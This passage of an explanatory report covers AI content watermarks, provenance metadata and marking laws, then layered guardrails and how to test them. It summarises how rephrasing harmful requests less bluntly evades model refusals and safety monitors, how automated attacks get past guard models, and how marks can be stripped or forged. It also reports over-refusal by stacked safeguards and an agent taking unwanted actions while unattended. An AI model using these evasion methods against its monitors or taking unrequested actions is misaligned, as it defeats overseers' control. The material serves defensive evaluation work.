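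The AI Act will separately require automatic logs from systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to set health insurance prices, but probably not a chatbot that only explains cover. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the high-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the date of a photograph. The main standard for recording a file's origin in metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record is called a Content Credential. The software that makes or edits a file writes a note about its origin, calculates a hash of the content and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the note and whether the content has changed since.

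Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) notes that camera manufacturers and photo-editing software use the same standard, so a credential can record that a picture came from a camera as well as that an AI made it. Claude attaches a credential to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images. The signature makes the credential hard to alter but doesn't keep it attached to the file. A screenshot, a change of format or an ordinary re-save can remove it, and the resulting file looks like any other file without a credential.

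To deal with this, the Commission's code also requires most content to carry an imperceptible watermark in the image, sound or video itself. *Content Credentials*, a 2025 information sheet by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, describes "durable" credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint to help people retrieve a credential that has become detached. A fingerprint here is a compact description of how an image looks or a recording sounds, which software can match against a database.

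The insurer should read any credential on a doctor's note before its own upload software converts the file and strips the credential out. If the credential shows that an AI tool processed the image, staff have a reason to look further, though a clinic may also use AI to prepare genuine notes. They learn almost nothing from a missing credential. Either way, they have to check with the clinic.

### How a text watermark works

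Ordinary text copied from a chatbot can't carry metadata, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. In one simple scheme, software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary in half, then favours one half by making the model slightly more likely to choose words from it. The division changes at every word, so a reader sees no pattern. Somebody with the key can check for the mark by reconstructing each division and counting the favoured words.

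Text written without the key should contain favoured words about half the time. In 200 words, that gives an average of 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.1. If the text contains 140 favoured words, the test statistic is:

z = (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7

The count is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. Unmarked text would reach it by chance less than once in 100 million times, if each word is an independent draw. For a text of *n* words in which a share *f* is favoured, the formula becomes:

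z = (2*f* − 1) × √*n*

Because *z* grows with the square root of the text's length, a text a quarter as long gives a *z* half as large. Editing the text lowers *f*. The table gives the expected result if the model chooses favoured words 70 percent of the time.

| Text | Words | Favoured words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's text, unchanged | 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| A short excerpt | 50 | 35 | 2.8 |
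| A person rewrites half of it in one block | 200 | 120 | 2.8 |
| A person replaces every other word at random | 200 | 110 | 1.4 |
| A person's text with ten words corrected by the model, all favoured | 200 | 105 | 0.7 |
| The model's text, translated by a tool without a watermark | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Scattered edits do more damage to a watermark than a rewritten block because each division of the vocabulary depends on the preceding word. If each word has a 50% chance of being replaced, only about a quarter of the words in the edited text are original words that still follow the same word as before. The rest match the key no better than chance.

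A z of 2.8 is weaker evidence than it may seem. About one unmarked 50-word text in 300 would contain 35 or more favoured words. If the insurer screened 30,000 short emails from members at that threshold, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The chatbot's physiotherapy answer was only 19 words long, too short for the test to be very useful.

Claude's watermark differs from this scheme in how it chooses between words. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. The watermark instead derives that number from the key and the preceding words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Neither word becomes more likely overall, but somebody with the key can check whether a long run of such choices matches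 it.

Text cannot carry the watermark where only one word is right. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, and much computer code is just as constrained. An accurate statement of a visit limit would carry little watermark for the same reason. A translation by Claude does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it.

In a live trial covering about 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between answers with and without the watermark. This counts against some critics' argument that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. The trial is now two years old, and it measured whether users noticed a loss of quality, not whether the watermark survived once they copied and edited the text. According to Uuk's newsletter, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired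 the drafting of the Commission's code, thinks quality suffers only in very short texts. The code therefore exempts free-form text of up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

### What a watermark can show

A detected watermark shows that a particular company's model probably helped produce the text. It cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. It also contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation, so the insurer could not use it to trace an answer to a particular session of its chatbot.

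Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI mark even if they used Claude only to clean up, translate or format them. This is true of translations and of files to which Claude attaches a credential. It is less of a concern for proofreading, because a few corrections may not be enough for the watermark to be detected. If an insurance plan member writes an appeal in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the letter to the insurer will carry a watermark, but that doesn't make it less truthful.

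A missing watermark is even weaker evidence, because the text may be short or heavily edited, or may come from another company's model, which has a different key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks in December 2026. Six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how much the model varies its word choices. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives a recall or false positive rate for its detector, so outsiders cannot yet tell how often it works on ordinary edited text.

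Most people cannot use Anthropic's watermark detector, which the company offers in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and to selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. An insurer that wanted to check members' letters might not qualify. The Commission's code permits this restriction for text because a less reliable detector could mislead the public. Detectors for other marks must be free and generally open to anyone who may come across the content.

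### Detectors that need no mark

Other software, such as Pangram, tries to recognise AI writing without a key by looking for phrasing that is common in AI text. It can examine text from any model, including one whose developer adds no watermark, but people also use these phrases, and the phrasing common in AI text changes from one model version to the next.

The Commission's code calls this forensic detection and makes it optional. The experts who drafted the code did not consider it mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Developers who offer it may share the results only with verified experts.

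Suppose the insurer ran a detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent on 2,000 letters of appeal, 400 of them written by AI. The detector would flag 360 of the AI letters and 32 that people had written themselves. Refusing those 32 appeals would be unfair, and refusing the other 360 would be little better, because using AI to write a letter is not evidence of fraud.

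### Whether platforms keep and read the marks

A mark helps the public only if the platforms that distribute content preserve it and look for it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested this on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which have promised to label AI content. In its first audit, in 2025, Indicator published 516 posts over three weeks and found that the five platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated material. In a second audit, in March 2026, it posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The platforms again labeled content inconsistently, including LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best.

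Part of the problem is that companies write their marks in different places. Meta records an image's origin in a metadata field designed by IPTC, a standards body for the news media, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA. IPTC notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and infers that those three platforms don't examine its field. That is a likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because Instagram belongs to Meta and may have other ways of recognising Meta's images.

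The audits counted the labels that users could see, so they show that labelling was unreliable but not how often the metadata survived. A platform might keep a file's metadata without showing a label, or show a label and strip the metadata from the copy that people download.

People can also defeat marks deliberately. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that fairly simple processing could remove, forge or degrade them. A forged mark could discredit a genuine photograph. The Commission's code requires developers to preserve existing metadata where they can when their systems transform a file, and to prohibit customers from deliberately removing it. But it only encourages developers that also run platforms to preserve metadata on those platforms, where the audits found the weakness.

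### Marking and labelling laws in December 2026

Several jurisdictions now require some form of marking. The table compares the rules in the EU, China and California.

| Law | In application since | Content | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 | Text, images, audio and video | Developers add detectable marks and ensure that users know when they are dealing with an AI; organisations that publish deepfakes and some public-interest text label them |
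| China's measures for labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | AI services add visible labels and hidden ones in metadata; platforms check for them |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video | Large developers add hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector |

The EU's marking rules have applied to older systems only since their grace period ended on 2 December. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms both dates and lists standard editing, such as spelling correction, as an exception. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

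The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the rules began to apply, so companies had little time to study the official interpretation. The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that they apply only after formal adoption, once every language version is ready.

A developer can comply by following the code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that choose another route have to justify their measures to national authorities case by case. By 18 November, the Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of them to the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The maker of Grok was not among them. Koopman (2026) had reported in August, in *ChatGPT might follow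 Claude's watermark pledge*, that Grok looked set to take a different approach from its biggest rivals.

For now, anyone who finds an unlabelled image has to try each company's detector in turn. According to IPTC, the code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, with either a shared system that sends queries to the right detector or a public signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use.

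China's rules put more of the work on platforms. A platform that finds a hidden label has to tell users that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the uploader declares the content as AI-made, it has to label the content as possibly AI-generated. If it only detects other signs of AI, it has to label the content as suspected to be AI-generated. The labels show users how strong the platform's evidence is, but the "suspected" label depends on the kind of detection that the EU's experts considered immature.

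California's legislature postponed its act from January to August 2026, and it took effect in the same week as Europe's rules, according to the US law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The act applies to developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and it does not cover text. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms must start detecting and disclosing provenance data on 1 January 2027, which would address the failure that Indicator found.

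The insurer's obligations under these laws would be modest. If it served members in the EU, it would have to make sure they knew they were talking to an AI. Its private answers would not need a label, because the EU's labelling duty for text covers only published material on matters of public interest. Even then, the duty lapses if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. If the insurer rents a recent Claude model, its chatbot's text already carries a watermark in every country, because Anthropic has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. The watermark would not help settle the physiotherapy complaint, because nobody disputes that a chatbot wrote the answer.

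## Combining guardrails in layers

An insurer that adopted all of these safeguards would run a grounding check, a harm filter, account limits and an audit record on the same conversations. Security engineers call this layering, or defence in depth, and commercial services already do it. Microsoft's content filter for Azure, its cloud service, runs the prompt and the answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers can add others for jailbreaks and for text or code that matches known sources.

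A second layer adds less protection if it fails on the same cases as the first. Three studies published between August and October 2026 measured how often that happens.

### The choices behind a layer

*Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 studies and presents a taxonomy of runtime guardrails, which act while a system is in use. The taxonomy is for agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, but most of it also applies to chatbots. The right-hand column below applies it to a hypothetical guardrail that checks whether every passage the insurer's chatbot fetches comes from the member's current plan year.

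| Design choice | Options in the taxonomy | The plan-year check |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Prompts, intermediate results or final results; or one part of the system, such as its memory, plans, tools or knowledge bases | Passages from the document store |
| Action | Thirteen, including block, filter, flag, modify, retry, defer and human intervention | Search again, then bring in a person |
| Rule | Uniform, ranked by priority or dependent on context; hard (no exceptions) or soft | Hard, and the same for every member |
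| Scope | Industry regulation, company policy, a team's technical limits or a user's preferences | Company policy |
| Type of data | Text, images, audio or a mixture | Text |
| Technique | Fixed rules, machine learning or both | Fixed rule |

This check runs before the model writes anything, so it would have stopped the physiotherapy error that the grounding check let through.

The taxonomy also lists 14 qualities to look for in a guardrail, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy, fairness and traceability. Some of these conflict. Fixed rules are easy to inspect but handle unforeseen cases poorly, while machine learning handles them better but needs more data and computation. Shamsujjoha and colleagues also separate customizability, which lets an operator adjust a guardrail, from adaptability, which lets the guardrail adjust itself to new threats. For an insurer that has to state an error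 rate, customizability is easier to manage, because a guardrail that adjusts itself may no longer have the error rate that staff measured last month.

*SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks, adds the practical criterion of whether a guardrail works on a model whose internals the operator cannot see. The insurer rents its model and cannot see its internals, so it can use only guardrails that meet this criterion.

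The "Swiss cheese" in the title is an older metaphor from risk management. Each guardrail is a slice with holes in it, and a risk gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. Shamsujjoha and colleagues argue that the holes lie in different places, so one layer often covers the gaps in another. They did not test their design in operation, and the metaphor can't show where the holes are. An outdated plan document, for example, leaves the same gap in every layer that relies on it.

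### What a second layer is worth

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers but nobody works out their value. The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. If two layers each miss 10 percent of bad answers and fail independently, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Out of 1,000 bad answers, the first layer misses 100 and the second catches 90 of those, leaving 10.

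That assumes the second layer does as well on the first layer's leftovers as on any other bad answers. Often it won't, because the leftovers include the most deceptive ones. The correlation φ (phi) measures the overlap between two layers' misses. It is 0 when a miss by one layer tells you nothing about the other, and 1 when both miss exactly the same answers. For miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint miss rate is:

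*p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two layers each miss 10 percent, the square root is 0.09. With a φ of 0.6, both layers miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Extra catches by the second layer, per 1,000 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

At 0.6 the second layer still helps, but it lets through more than six times as many bad answers as multiplication predicts.

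False alarms add up when any one layer can stop a message, because a harmless message has to get past all of them. Three independent layers that each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless messages together flag 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent. If they all flagged the same harmless messages, the total would stay at 1 percent. A layer that differs from the others therefore catches more bad answers but also tends to add new false alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold the total number of false alarms fixed.

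### Catching what the model would have refused

A guardrail in front of a model adds protection only when it stops a harmful request that the model would have answered. Suppose the model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. Guard A flags 76 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20, while guard B flags 20 of the 80 and 16 of the other 20. Guard A has a recall of 80 percent and guard B only 36 percent, but 16 harmful answers get through with guard A and only 4 with guard B. Flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents no harmful answer, though it may help staff spot a suspicious account.

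In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions with the same intent, from indirect to blunt. Karne gave each version to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a less blunt one. For 297 of these requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

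Karne then tested seven monitors. Four are guard models that read the request, and three read Gemma's activations as it processes the request. Each had a threshold at which it flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts. The first three columns of figures are for the indirect versions.

| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests the model answered | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
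|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

Every monitor did better on the requests it didn't need to catch. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap on indirect requests was small, and it almost disappeared when Karne repeated the test with another model, Qwen3-32B. Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B refused in a blunt version but answered in a milder one.

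Stacking two monitors helped little. When each monitor kept its own threshold, the best pair cut misses from 153 to 108 but raised the false positive rate to 1.8 percent, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that rate. When the pair as a whole was held to a 1 percent false positive rate, flagging a request whenever either monitor flagged it never beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. A stack of all seven monitors missed 184.

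Overlapping misses explain only part of this. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed together more often than independent monitors would have, but the best pair's 163 misses were not far above the 149 that independence predicts. Most of the gain disappeared because each monitor needed a stricter threshold to keep the pair's false positive rate at 1 percent. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms could instead loosen the threshold on a single monitor. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, WildGuard alone missed 39 of the 344, down from 177.

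Karne proposes that both the model and its monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100 percent of the requests that the model had answered, up from 26 percent, while random shifts made almost no difference.

Retraining a guardrail worked better than stacking guardrails. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, reset its threshold to give a 1 percent false positive rate, and tested it on the other 197.

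| Training data | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with an alarming word flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
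| The same, with extra harmless examples that contain alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training only on harmful requests made the guard treat indirect wording as suspicious in itself. Adding harmless requests with the same range of wording fixed most of that, and average recall on 24 other benchmarks rose from 44 to 55 percent. The remaining false alarms would affect people like the insurer's member who writes that the paperwork is killing them, because even the final version flagged such messages about twelve times as often as the original guard did.

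All seven monitors judged the request before the model had answered, so the results don't cover guards that read the finished answer. The requests were also in English, with no earlier conversation.

### A stack of seven defences

It is easy to observe that different safeguards miss some of the same attacks, but hard to explain why. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built a stack of seven safeguards: a guard model, two probes, two filters for unusual text, an instruction that prompts the model to refuse, and a component that queries the model with several altered copies of a request and takes a majority vote. They ran automated attacks against each safeguard separately, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs. The main model they protected was Vicuna-7B, which is old and has weak safeguards of its own.

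Without any safeguard, 74 percent of attacks succeeded. The guard model cut this to 3 percent and the voting component cut it to 65 percent, while the other five made no measurable difference. Among the six safeguards other than the guard model, the φ correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the overlap in successful attacks between pairs of safeguards with the overlap on a model with no safeguards. Two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62. The largest value for any pair of safeguards was 0.026 higher, which is less than the 0.094 by which the estimates for the unprotected model varied. Because the overlap is about the same without safeguards, the results don't show that any pairing of mechanisms causes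 it.

Unrelated guards can fail together just because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose that two guards each miss 64 percent of the hardest tenth of harmful requests and 4 percent of the rest, so each misses 10 percent overall. Even if they fail independently on requests of equal difficulty, together they miss 4.2 percent, about four times the 1 percent predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for it lowered the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 percent. On Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, the drop was only 34 percent.

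These values of φ can't be used in the joint-miss formula, because the formula applies only when both layers receive the same message, and each safeguard was tested with attacks tailored to it. When every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts, φ reached 1.0 for one pair, but only because neither safeguard in that pair blocked a prompt or changed a response.

Attacking the whole stack at once was more informative than testing each safeguard separately. Based on the separate tests, the six safeguards other than the guard model should have let through 47 percent of attacks when combined. They actually let through 57 percent, compared with 65 percent for the best of the six alone. With the guard model included, the stack let through 2 percent, but the guard model alone let through only 3 percent, so the difference is too small to show that the other six helped. The 3 percent figure also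 applies to only one attack. A different automated attack got past the guard model 19 percent of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

The full stack's effect on harmless prompts was clearer. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100. The safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them when tested separately, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model responds, so two together can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen to test over-refusal.

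Some stacks add less overhead. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences against false memories planted in an agent, using only harmless conversations for the test. Together the defences added 4.5 percent to the tokens processed, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But two of the four never acted, and another withheld at least one memory on 15 percent of the questions. A blind audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only 2 of them, a problem that an operator looking only at accuracy would have missed.

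### Rules and judges on agents' actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a combination that nearly followed the multiplication rule. Yang tested gates, which decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One gate was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

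The pattern rules missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. Multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 1.4 percent, and the observed rate was 1.3 percent, or 7 of 560. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent should have jointly missed 1.1 percent, but they missed 5.2 percent, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

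*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges are worth 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge are worth 2.1. Across all the pairs in the main test, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge between 1.8 and 2.1. Even a pair of judges from different companies, OpenAI and DeepSeek, was worth less than 1.4 layers.

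A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the expanded rules caught no more of the dangerous actions that three judges had missed. The judges had already caught nearly every dangerous action that the pack newly recognised.

Miss rates also depended on whether a request for human review counted as catching the action. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if those counted as caught and 9.8 percent if they didn't. The lower figure would be fair for the insurer during office hours, but not at night if nobody reads the queue.

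Fixed rules are not a general remedy, since they missed 53 percent of 87 dangerous actions from areas they weren't written for. The test also included no attackers who adapted to the gates, and someone who knew the rules' patterns could write around them. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but too few actions got past both to establish that they fail independently. On another team's collection of risky code, where every gate missed most cases, pairing the rules with a judge gave a result only about halfway between what complete overlap and independence would produce. It is still unknown whether an agent's layers fail independently enough to give real assurance, according to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026).

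### Layers that see different information

A second language model that checks the same answer against the same passage would probably add the least to the insurer's system, although it is the obvious second layer. It would have the same difficulties with language as the first judge and would rely on the same outdated document. A check against the membership record uses different evidence. In the hypothetical design below, each layer either uses evidence that the others don't or does a different job with the same evidence.

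| Layer | Information it uses | Failure it can catch | If the check times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-year rule | Membership record and the edition of each passage | The search fetches last year's plan | Search again, then pass the question to staff |
| Grounding judge | Answer and passages | The model misreads the right clause | Send a link to the plan document in place of the answer |
| Self-harm guard | Whole conversation | A member in despair asks only about a form | Show the approved crisis message and alert staff |
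| Document rule | Requested action and type of file | A user asks for a new date on a doctor's note | Refuse the edit |
| Account monitor | Requests over several weeks | One account asks about five injuries in a month | Let the conversation go on and check later |

Giving a layer more information can also make it less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models and found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to their input could change their verdicts. The self-harm guard should therefore receive the conversation but not the plan documents.

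Layers also differ in strength. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent programs call a language model. It distinguishes between a rule stated only in the prompt, a rule checked by the program's code, and a rule the model cannot break because it lacks the necessary tool. For the insurer, an instruction not to alter medical notes is the weakest form. Removing the chatbot's file-editing tool is much stronger, although the chatbot could still retype an altered note as ordinary text, so its answers need a check as well. Counting the checks would be a poor way to measure protection, since 82 percent of the calls in the study had checks both before and after them, but only 5.3 percent met every requirement that the call's purpose implied.

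### When a check times out

Every check needs a time limit, because a member will wait only so long for a reply. Shamsujjoha and colleagues include such time limits in their taxonomy. The insurer still has to decide whether, when a check times out, the system sends the answer without it (failing open) or withholds the answer (failing closed).

Time-outs tend to cluster when traffic is heavy or a supplier has an outage, so a guard that fails open may have zero recall during those periods even if its average recall stays high. If 2 percent of the insurer's grounding checks time out and the software sends those answers anyway, average recall falls only from 90 percent to 88.2 percent. Two guards that run on the same supplier's servers can stop working at the same time, even if their methods are very different.

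Failing closed everywhere would be a mistake too, because a suicidal member would get an error message. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, offers a better pattern. If its checker fails, the robot rejects ordinary commands but can still carry out a few preapproved emergency actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help. The equivalent for the insurer is the crisis message that clinicians have already approved. The insurer's software should store that message locally so it can still show it when the service fails.

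The audit record should list a time-out of the grounding check separately from a pass. Otherwise staff who investigate a wrong answer will believe that the check approved it, and may spend days adjusting a threshold when the fault was a slow server.

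## Testing a guardrail before relying on it

After the hypothetical insurer has chosen its layers, it has to test how well each one works on its own members' messages. There is little official guidance on this. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published best practices for AI evaluations in July 2026 but did not cover tests of safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". According to ANSI (2026), the US standards institute, a later NIST draft offers a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations.

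Suppose the insurer wants to test a guard model that flags requests to forge or alter medical documents. All the figures for this guard are hypothetical.

### State the harm and collect cases

"Medical fraud" is too vague to test against. The insurer could instead write, "A user gets the chatbot to produce or alter a medical document that could support a false claim." Staff would then count usable documents and ignore messages that only mention fraud. The insurer should also specify whom it wants to stop, because a guard that deters an impulsive member may do little against a practised forger.

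The insurer should decide what result would be good enough before anyone sees a score. Engineers who set the target afterwards will be tempted to pick one that the guard already meets. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, point out that a performance threshold reflects value judgments, and that choosing one is a separate decision from choosing what to measure. The insurer's management asks for a recall of at least 90 percent and no more than one flag per 1,000 harmless requests.

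The harmless cases should be a random sample of real traffic over several weeks, so that they include busy days and odd questions. Before launch, emails to the call centre can stand in for chatbot messages. Random sampling is a much harder way to find bad cases, because if one request in 1,000 is bad, staff would have to read about 300,000 requests to find 300. Staff can instead take some bad cases from past fraud investigations and have several people write others. They should be cautious with written examples, since the detector that scored almost perfectly on HaluEval seems to have learned the style of answers written for the test.

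### Label with more than one person

At least two people should label each case without seeing each other's answers or the guard's score. Their overall agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers read 500 requests, each marks 20 as attempted forgery, and they agree on 476 of the 500, or 95.2 percent. They both marked only 8 requests, while 24 others have a mark from just one of them. So they agree on only a quarter of the requests that either found suspicious. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

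κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 4 percent of requests at random would agree on 92.3 percent of them (0.96² + 0.04²). The reviewers' kappa is therefore about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Disagreements between reviewers often show where a rule is unclear. "Can you fix the year on my doctor's note?" could be a request for an honest correction or a forgery, but the insurer bans editing medical documents, so reviewers can label the request without guessing the customer's intent. "What would the note have to say for you to pay?" is harder to label. Reviewers can also change their standards as they read more examples, so they should relabel an early batch at the end. A third person can decide the remaining disputes, and staff should report the guard's results on those cases separately.

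### Set the threshold on harmless traffic

Staff run the guard over 20,000 harmless requests and rank the scores. To flag one harmless request in 1,000, they set the threshold just below the twentieth-highest score. They use harmless traffic because it is plentiful and resembles the requests the guard will screen, whereas the bad test cases are partly guesses about what forgers will write.

Unlabelled traffic would make the threshold unreliable. A random 20,000 requests would include about 20 bad ones, and a good guard would score many of them highest. If staff mistook these for harmless requests, they could set the threshold so high that the guard caught only blatant forgeries. To prevent this, two people can read the few hundred requests with the highest scores and remove the bad ones. They could not sensibly read all 20,000, and a much smaller sample would not solve the problem, because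 with 1,000 requests a target of one in 1,000 would depend on a single message.

### Test on unseen cases, with and without the guardrail

Recall will look too high if staff measure it on cases they used to adjust the guard. They should set aside part of both collections at the start and use it only for the final test. All the wordings from one forger or one template should go either in the part set aside or in the rest. Otherwise, staff will test the guard on near copies of cases they used to adjust it. If they change the guard after seeing the result, they need new cases for the next test.

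They then run the whole chatbot on the unseen cases twice, once with the guardrail and once without.

| Result | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests that produced a usable document, out of 400 | 60 | 12 |
| Harmless requests answered properly, out of 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,898 |

The guard flagged 360 of the 400 bad requests, but it prevented only 48 usable documents, because the model would have refused most of the others anyway. It also spoiled two good answers. The guard did not cause the failures on the other 100 harmless requests, so a better guard would not help those members. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so staff should run every case several times with and without the guard.

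Finding the cause of a failure can be harder than counting failures. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who built products with language models. They describe teams that collected evaluation data but could not tell whether a fault lay in the prompt, the retrieval or the model. Switching off one component at a time helps narrow down the cause, as does the insurer's audit record.

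OpenAI made a similar comparison for a model that works unattended for long periods. It replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had taken unwanted actions, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Replaying incidents is a sensible way to test a fix, but a safeguard built in response to known incidents will probably do better on those than on new ones.

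### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the insurer's chatbot receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are bad, and the guard has a recall of 90 percent. The guard will catch 900 of the bad requests regardless of its false positive rate, which applies only to the 999,000 harmless ones.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
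| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

If *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

*br*/(*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Better recall barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. Even a guard that caught all 1,000 bad requests would be right in only 9 percent of its alarms at a 1 percent false positive rate. Lowering that rate to 0.1 percent would cut the time needed to review every alarm from 545 hours to about 95, at three minutes per alarm.

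The share of alarms that are false also depends heavily on the mix of cases. On a test set with 500 bad requests and 500 harmless ones, the guard with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise 450 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 99 percent of its alarms would be right. A supplier could honestly quote that figure even though 92 percent of the alarms the buyer saw in daily use would be false.

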